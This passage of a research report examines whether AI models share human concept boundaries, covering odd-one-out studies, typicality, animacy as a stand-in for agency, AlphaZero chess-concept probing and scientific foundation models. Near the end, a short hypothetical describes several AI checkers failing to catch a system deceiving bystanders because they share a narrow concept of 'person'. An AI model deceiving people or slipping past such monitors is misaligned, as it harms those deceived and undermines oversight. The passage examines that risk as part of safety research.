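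The odd-one-out task mostly tests broad categories. If a tenth of the kinds of object were animals, only about one random triplet in a thousand would contain three animals and force a choice among them. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) makes this point about a larger set of 4.7 million choices, and warns that training a model to match them emphasises broad categories over narrow ones. A follow-up by the same group, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), aims to match people at several levels of detail and includes a new dataset, Levels. Such agreement is useful to engineers and shows that people can teach a model their categories, but it doesn't show that the model would find them unaided.

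Models and people may also give the same answer for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) extracted the dimensions that best explained the choices of each. People relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something is an animal, while the networks relied much more on visual properties. Both would group a cat with a dog rather than a lorry. But a network that relied on colour and shape might group a ladybird with a red button, while a person would group it with other insects.

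Language models seem to agree with people better on the odd-one-out task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who collected odd-one-out choices for the THINGS objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They explained each set of choices with 66 dimensions, including ones for animals and for fine-grained patterns, and the models' dimensions closely matched people's. This is strong evidence that the models share people's broad categories, but it is only weak evidence of where those categories come from, since both models learned from text that already contained them.

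### Typical and borderline members

A model can agree with people about which things belong to a category but organise the category differently. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports that language models form broad categories like people's but do much worse at matching people's judgments of how typical each member is.

Answers to simple requests support the same conclusion. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name a member of various categories and compared their answers with people's first answers in earlier research. It found the following for the 14 categories with full data on people:

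| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving the most common answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of different answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The effective number is the number of equally common answers that would give the same variety. Models agreed with each other much more than people agreed with each other. Models and people had the same most common answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' answers also appeared among the people's answers. The comparison is not a matched experiment, and a model's first answer may depend on its chat training as well as on what it represents as typical.

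People disagree most about whether something belongs to a category when it is far from a typical example. THINGS pictures show objects that people can easily name, so they include few borderline cases. A model could match people on every such picture and still differ on whether a particular carved log is a chair. Similarly, agreement that the rule about never deceiving a person covers an adult typing into a chat window is weak evidence of agreement on less typical cases, such as someone whose messages an assistant writes for them.

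### Animacy as a substitute for agency

Recognising an agent involves more than finding an object or naming its category, because agents gather information and act on it. Many studies use animacy instead of agency. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) describes animacy as a long-known organising principle of the ventral visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects, and counts a picture as animate if its subject falls under "animal" in WordNet, a database of word meanings. People and models seem to share this distinction, since Du and colleagues found a dimension for animals in both people and language models, and vision models represent animals in ways that match people's judgements.

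However, a shared animal dimension could reflect how animals look. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* (2019) cites research in which curved features alone were enough to separate animate from inanimate things. A network trained on photographs could learn to rely on the same features, and would then separate cats from chairs as people do without representing anything about what cats want or do.

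*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the concept of animacy inside language models, defines animate things as living, agentive or capable of intentional action. It notes that animacy affects grammar in many languages, and that readers tend to interpret animate things as the ones performing an action. A language model could learn the difference between animate and inanimate things from sentences alone. But it could also learn to treat firms as agents, because people write sentences such as "the firm sued its supplier".

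The table compares the two available substitutes, animal labels and movement, with how people describe some of the examples used so far.

| Thing | Is it an animal? | Does it move as one unit when pushed? | Do people describe it as an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cushion | No | Yes | No |
| *E. coli* bacterium | No | Yes | Biologists often do |
| Firm | No | No | Often |
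| Financial market | No | No | Sometimes |

Using animal labels to identify agents correctly includes a cat and excludes a cushion, but misses a bacterium and a firm. Using movement includes the cat and the bacterium, but also wrongly includes the cushion. Combining the two still misses the firm, because its staff and offices don't move together.

Both substitutes also fail to test where a model draws an agent's boundary. An animal label applies to something whose edges someone has already chosen, so it can't show whether a model's boundary around a person includes their phone, or whether its boundary around an AI system includes the tools that system controls. None of the probes, odd-one-out tasks or animacy measures above tests the boundary of a group or an organisation. They are reasonable evidence that models will separate an animal from its surroundings, but very little evidence that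 models will agree with people about where a firm ends.

Researchers could test agency separately from appearance by showing a model videos of two identical-looking robots, one that follows a fixed path and one that steers around obstacles to reach a charger. If they moved the charger, a model that represents agency should predict that only the second robot changes course. They could run a similar test for firms by writing a story in which a firm replaces all its staff and checking whether the model still expects the firm to pay its old debts, though a language model might have learned that answer from legal texts.

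## What to expect of learners that surpass humans

Most of the models compared so far learned from human data, and few outperform people at the tasks researchers tested. But a rule such as "never deceive a person" also has to keep its meaning in systems that predict the world better than people do. These systems already exist in narrow fields such as chess and materials physics, and researchers have examined the internals of some of them.

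### Three predictions

A more capable learner could keep the boundaries humans draw between categories, keep them as a coarse layer and add finer ones, or replace them. Human knowledge has developed in all three ways. People distinguished cats from other animals long before anyone knew about genes, and biologists kept that boundary. People treated jade as one stone until a chemist showed in 1863 that the name covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They kept the category but divided it in two. Many people once counted whales as fish, and zoologists reclassified them as mammals.

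The measures in this report would give different results in each case. Suppose people group four cats and four lorries by kind, and within each kind they see two pairs, such as two sleeping cats and two running ones. Mutual kNN with k = 3 tests the broad groups, because each item has three others of its kind, and k = 1 tests the pairs.

| What the system does | Overlap with people, k = 3 | Overlap with people, k = 1 |
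|---|---|---|
| Keeps the groups and the pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keeps the groups but pairs cats by breed and lorries by make | 1.00 | 0 |
| Groups everything by colour, with two cats and two lorries in each group | 0.33 | 0 |
| Chance level | 0.43 | 0.14 |

(The example assumes that people's pairs never share a breed, make or colour.)

A low score at k = 1 could mean that the system represents distinctions people don't make, or that its fine structure is noise. Comparing several strong systems would help tell these apart, because noise should differ between systems unless they share data or architecture. A low score at k = 3 could also mislead, because a system that groups things by colour may still encode the category "cat", but less prominently, just as a model that groups cars by pose may still encode their make.

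### Why a rising trend doesn't choose between them

The three predictions are much the same for models below human ability. A weak model confuses things that people tell apart, so it will become more like people as it improves, whether it later stops there, adds detail or moves away. Similarly, a gifted pupil in an age that counted whales as fish would first have learned to agree with her teachers about whales, and could only have come to disagree later, perhaps after dissecting one. Growing similarity to people as models approach human ability is therefore about equally probable under each prediction, so by Bayes' rule, from the opening section, it hardly changes the odds.

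Human data makes the problem worse. To predict the next word of a book that classifies whales as fish, a model needs the author's category. Language models will therefore represent many human categories simply because they have to predict what people write, even if a better account of the world would not include them.

The trends that do reach human ability don't settle the matter either. Linsley and colleagues found that the fit between image networks and monkey visual cortex fell among the most accurate networks they compared. Koepke and colleagues found that similarity to vision models stopped rising for the recent language models they tested. Both results could be early signs that models are moving away from human boundaries. They would also be expected if models had already learned a coarse layer that they share with people and were now improving in other ways.

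### The argument from limited memory and computation

One reason to expect divergence is that people summarise partly because they have to. Nobody can remember the position of every hair on a cat. A simple way to write down the trade-off is

cost = prediction error + β × (number of bits in the summary)

where β is the price of a bit to the learner, which is high for a person and lower for a large computer.

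For example, suppose it takes 1 bit to tell a cat from a lorry, and this cuts the prediction error by 10 units. The breed takes 3 bits and cuts the error by another 0.6, and the position of every hair takes 10,000 bits and cuts it by 1 more. At β = 1, a distinction must cut the error by more than 1 unit per bit, so only the one between cats and lorries is worth including. At β = 0.1 the breed is worth including too, and at β = 0.00005 so are the hairs. In this example, lowering β adds detail without removing the broad category, so the human boundary survives as a coarse layer.

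But greater capacity can also move the boundaries between a learner's categories. Suppose temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 30 degrees, and a learner has to describe each day with one of a few labels, then guess the temperature from the label. With two labels, the best boundary is at 15 degrees. With three, the best boundaries are at 10 and 20. The learner with three labels predicts better, yet it groups 14 and 16 degrees together, while the learner with two labels separates them.

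Now suppose that half the days are between 0 and 5 degrees and the other half between 25 and 30. With two labels, the learner separates cold days from hot ones. The best use of a third label is to divide one of these groups, which leaves the boundary between cold and hot where it was. So whether extra capacity replaces a boundary or keeps it and adds finer distinctions depends largely on whether the world has a gap there. This is close to Wentworth's claim that the available abstractions form a discrete set, the part of his view that matters most for learners that surpass people.

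Some human concepts probably exist only because of human limits. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) compares strong chess players with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. Players call a move "safe" if it makes a later mistake less likely, and they may prefer it to a slightly better move because their time and energy are limited. AlphaZero can calculate far more, and often plays the move it rates best even if the position becomes complicated. Schut and colleagues offer this explanation of the differences only as a conjecture. It makes sense, though, because which moves are safe depends on who is playing, and a player who rarely miscalculates has little use for the concept.

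The other argument for divergence is that the theorem about natural latents assumes that two learners make the same predictions, and a learner that surpasses people doesn't make the same predictions as people. To someone who knows only how jade looks and feels, "jade" explains everything that two chips from one stone have in common. A chemist can also predict that if one chip is jadeite, the other will be too, so for the chemist "jade" no longer explains everything the chips share.

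### Why useful summaries might survive anyway

A defender can reply that a summary recoverable from many separate parts of a thing stays short and useful however much capacity a learner has. Suppose that an animal has 1,000 features that a learner hasn't yet observed, and that knowing the species removes 0.1 bits of uncertainty about each. Naming one species out of a million takes about 20 bits and saves 100 bits in describing those features. A learner with a thousand times more memory still gains by knowing the species, because more memory doesn't reveal features the learner hasn't observed.

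The jade example is also better for the defender than it first seems. Even by the chemist's standards, either chip is enough to show that the stone is jade. The chemist's category, the mineral, explains what the chips share, so by the theorem it must determine whether the stone is jade, and it does. People's category therefore doesn't have to be complete to survive, but a better predictor must still be able to recover it from the separate parts.

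This reply gives reason to expect that a system will keep the information in a human category, but not that it will represent that information in a convenient form. The gear learner that stored ωT and ω/T showed this. The argument is also much stronger for a category like "cat", which almost any part of the animal reveals, than for the ownership of a firm, which very few of the firm's parts reveal.

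The concept of a person is an awkward case. For most of history, a face, a voice or a page of conversation was enough to show that a person was present. Language models now produce conversation too, so text is a much less reliable sign. A learner that relies on what all these signs have in common might form a category such as "something that talks like a person", which would be a poor basis for a rule about deceiving people.

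### Human concepts in a program that taught itself chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good test because it surpasses people without having learned from them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that researchers had previously found human concepts only in networks trained on human data. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates from a chess position which moves are promising and who will win, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

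McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network at many points during training. They took 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation rules people wrote, and McGrath and colleagues programmed 116 others. For each concept and each layer, they fitted a probe by minimising

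(w·z − c)² + λ|w|

averaged over the positions, where z is the layer's list of numbers, c is the value of the concept, and the last term favours probes that use few neurons. For yes-or-no concepts, they used a similar classifier. They tested the probes on new positions and compared them with probes fitted to the raw board and to an untrained network.

For many concepts, probe accuracy was low until about step 32,000 of a one-million-step training run, then rose quickly. Accuracy usually increased with depth through the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

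Piece values are the clearest case. Beginners learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns and a rook about five. McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's estimate of who would win using only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights in this prediction came close to the conventional values. Concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) gained weight later than the pieces. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between early versions of the program and described much the same order.

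The probing results for AlphaZero are some of the best evidence that a learner without human data can arrive at human abstractions. Chess favours such convergence, though, because people and AlphaZero play by the same rules on the same board, and neither has to discover what the pieces are or how to sort them into kinds. The probes also used positions from human games, where human concepts should work best.

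Some concepts became harder to find in AlphaZero as it improved. The fit to Stockfish's score for threats rose during training, then fell as the program grew stronger. The score for material, meaning the pieces each side has, also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. A researcher who stopped measuring before the fit for threats fell would have seen only the rise, which is the problem with extrapolating trends described above.

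AlphaZero may still represent threats despite the fall. Stockfish's score is a short formula, and a grandmaster's idea of a threat is probably richer, so AlphaZero may have moved away from the formula and closer to the grandmaster's idea. It may also have encoded threats in a way that a linear probe can't detect. McGrath and colleagues could explain few of the patterns they found in the later layers, where any concepts that people lack would be most likely to appear.

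Some differences came from how each program divides the work between search and evaluation. In the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated White's chances compared with Stockfish, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish looks further ahead during exchanges of pieces, so its formula can ignore what happens next. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, and its network seems to make up for this by looking slightly ahead. So what a learner has to represent depends partly on the rest of the system.

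### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Probing for known concepts can't reveal unknown ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, with one entry for each neuron in a layer. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with continuations that it rejected. They then looked for the simplest v that was always at least as strong in the chosen one:

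minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …  subject to  v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's lists of numbers after t moves of the chosen and rejected continuations. For concepts that the program tries to avoid, the inequality reverses.

Schut and colleagues tested each resulting list by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version learned to choose the same moves as the final one. This test removed 97.6% of the lists.

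They also tested for novelty by running 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

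Each grandmaster then tried four puzzles for each of three or four of these concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

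Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which still leaves the gain more than two standard errors above zero.

The cause of the gain is less certain, because no grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have prompted the players to look for more unusual moves in general. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

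In one puzzle illustrating such a concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. With the pawn on h6, White can later give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still have the better game because Black's king is exposed. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice loses. This player solved none of four puzzles on the concept before training and two of four afterward.

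Chess players already know the ideas in that plan, such as provoking weaknesses and giving up material. AlphaZero's play is new in how it combines them and in when it sets aside the usual rule about protecting the queen. This fits the prediction that human boundaries survive as a coarse layer. Piece values remain a good summary, but AlphaZero is better at detecting when they mislead.

However, the method was bound to favour that result, because it kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples and that a list of numbers in a single layer could represent. Before any grandmaster saw the concepts, it would have excluded those too complicated or too foreign to teach. The novelty test also has a weakness. It passed human games through AlphaZero's network, so it is better evidence of which positions people reach than of what they understand.

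The results on one concept suggest that some ideas are hard to transfer even when they pass every filter. In the earlier version of the study, Schut and colleagues describe a plan that gives up a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before training, then rejected its move in a later puzzle because Black could try to keep the extra pawn. People tend to give more weight than AlphaZero does to material and the king's safety, and a few examples didn't change that.

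### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models offer a different kind of test because they predict things no unaided person can, such as the energy of a crystal from the positions of its atoms. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some take the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms, some take text codes for molecules (ethanol is "CCO"), and others take protein sequences or structures. Three are general language models.

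Models with different kinds of input represented small molecules in fairly similar ways. Similarity scores between text-based and coordinate-based models were higher than the best that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models, on a measure that, like mutual kNN, depends on close neighbours. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that for the molecules they used, which were near their resting shapes, a text code contains almost the same information as the coordinates. This supports the view that learners agree to the extent that their inputs preserve the same distinctions.

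Agreement between sequence and structure models was nearly twice as strong for proteins as in the best cases for small molecules. A protein's sequence largely determines how it folds, so learning about shape can help a model predict sequences. Some of the agreement is less surprising because models such as ESM3 and ProstT5 had trained on both sequences and structures.

Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. This apparent convergence on a single account of matter may partly reflect the training energies, which people calculated with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics. If the approximation is wrong somewhere, models that reproduce it accurately should all be wrong there in the same way. UMA and many of the others also trained on the same collection of materials, OMat24. Training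 data had more influence than architecture on which models were alike, at least for familiar materials.

The comparison changed when Edamadaka and colleagues used larger molecules that were unlike most of the models' training data.

| Inputs | Accurate models | Inaccurate models |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar materials | Similar to each other | Different from each other, each in its own way |
| Unfamiliar molecules | Hardly any | Similar to each other, but missing important information |

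On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did badly and represented almost the same information as each other. They now grouped by architecture instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models rely on whatever their design makes easy and lose features needed to describe the molecules.

A learner that goes beyond human knowledge will meet situations that nobody has recorded. If several such learners represent these situations in similar ways, they may have all discovered the same thing, or they may all be failing in the same way. Researchers need an independent measure of accuracy to tell which. They have one for the energy of a molecule but usually lack one for a category such as "person".

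High accuracy doesn't guarantee similar representations either. MACE-OFF, a model trained on small molecules, predicted their energies well but represented them differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and another model did beat it on a broader test. The difference could also come from the training data, since most of the coordinate-based models were trained on crystals.

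### Agreement among strong systems and agreement with people

Edamadaka and colleagues compared models only with each other, so their results could all hold even if no model divided matter as chemists do. An earlier study at Imperial College London found trends from the periodic table in seven models of atoms, which is some evidence that these models agree with people, though only about broad categories.

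Chess allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have trained AlphaZero several times and can compare each run with human play. McGrath and colleagues found that human concepts emerged in a very similar way in a second training run, but the runs were less alike in the moves they preferred. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many players consider two replies for Black equally good. They report that two of four training runs gave about 90% of their weight to one reply, while the other two gave 86% and 89% to the other. Strong systems can therefore share concepts and still make different choices when neither option is better.

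AlphaZero also learned openings by a different route from people. It began by treating all 20 possible first moves as equal and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven. Nearly all recorded human games before 1800 began with the same move, and by the end of the twentieth century top players' choices had widened to the equivalent of about four. AlphaZero and people still arrived at much the same piece values, which makes it more likely that these values follow from the rules of chess.

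AI systems can agree with each other without agreeing with people, and that difference could be dangerous in a system that has to obey rules about people. Suppose a company uses several AI systems to check whether another one is deceiving anyone, and all of them have a concept of "person" that excludes bystanders without accounts. The checkers would all report no problem even if the system were deceiving those bystanders. Their agreement would be reassuring only if someone had also compared their concept of "person" with people's, including on unusual cases.

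### What outside researchers can test

Nearly all the measures in this report require a model's internal numbers, and only the developers have these for the strongest commercial models. Outsiders can send inputs and read the answers, which is enough for tests like the odd-one-out task but not for comparing layers or fitting probes. Outside researchers therefore mostly study open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network. The three language models in the study by Edamadaka and colleagues were all open-weight, and none was among the most capable available.

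AlphaZero's weights aren't public either, and the studies of its concepts came largely from the company that built it. Its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, plays at the highest level of computer chess, so outsiders could repeat the probes on a program that surpasses people. There is no such substitute for the best closed general-purpose models as long as open ones trail them. If systems start to abandon human boundaries only after they surpass human ability, outsiders testing weaker models could find those boundaries intact even though the strongest models had already abandoned them.
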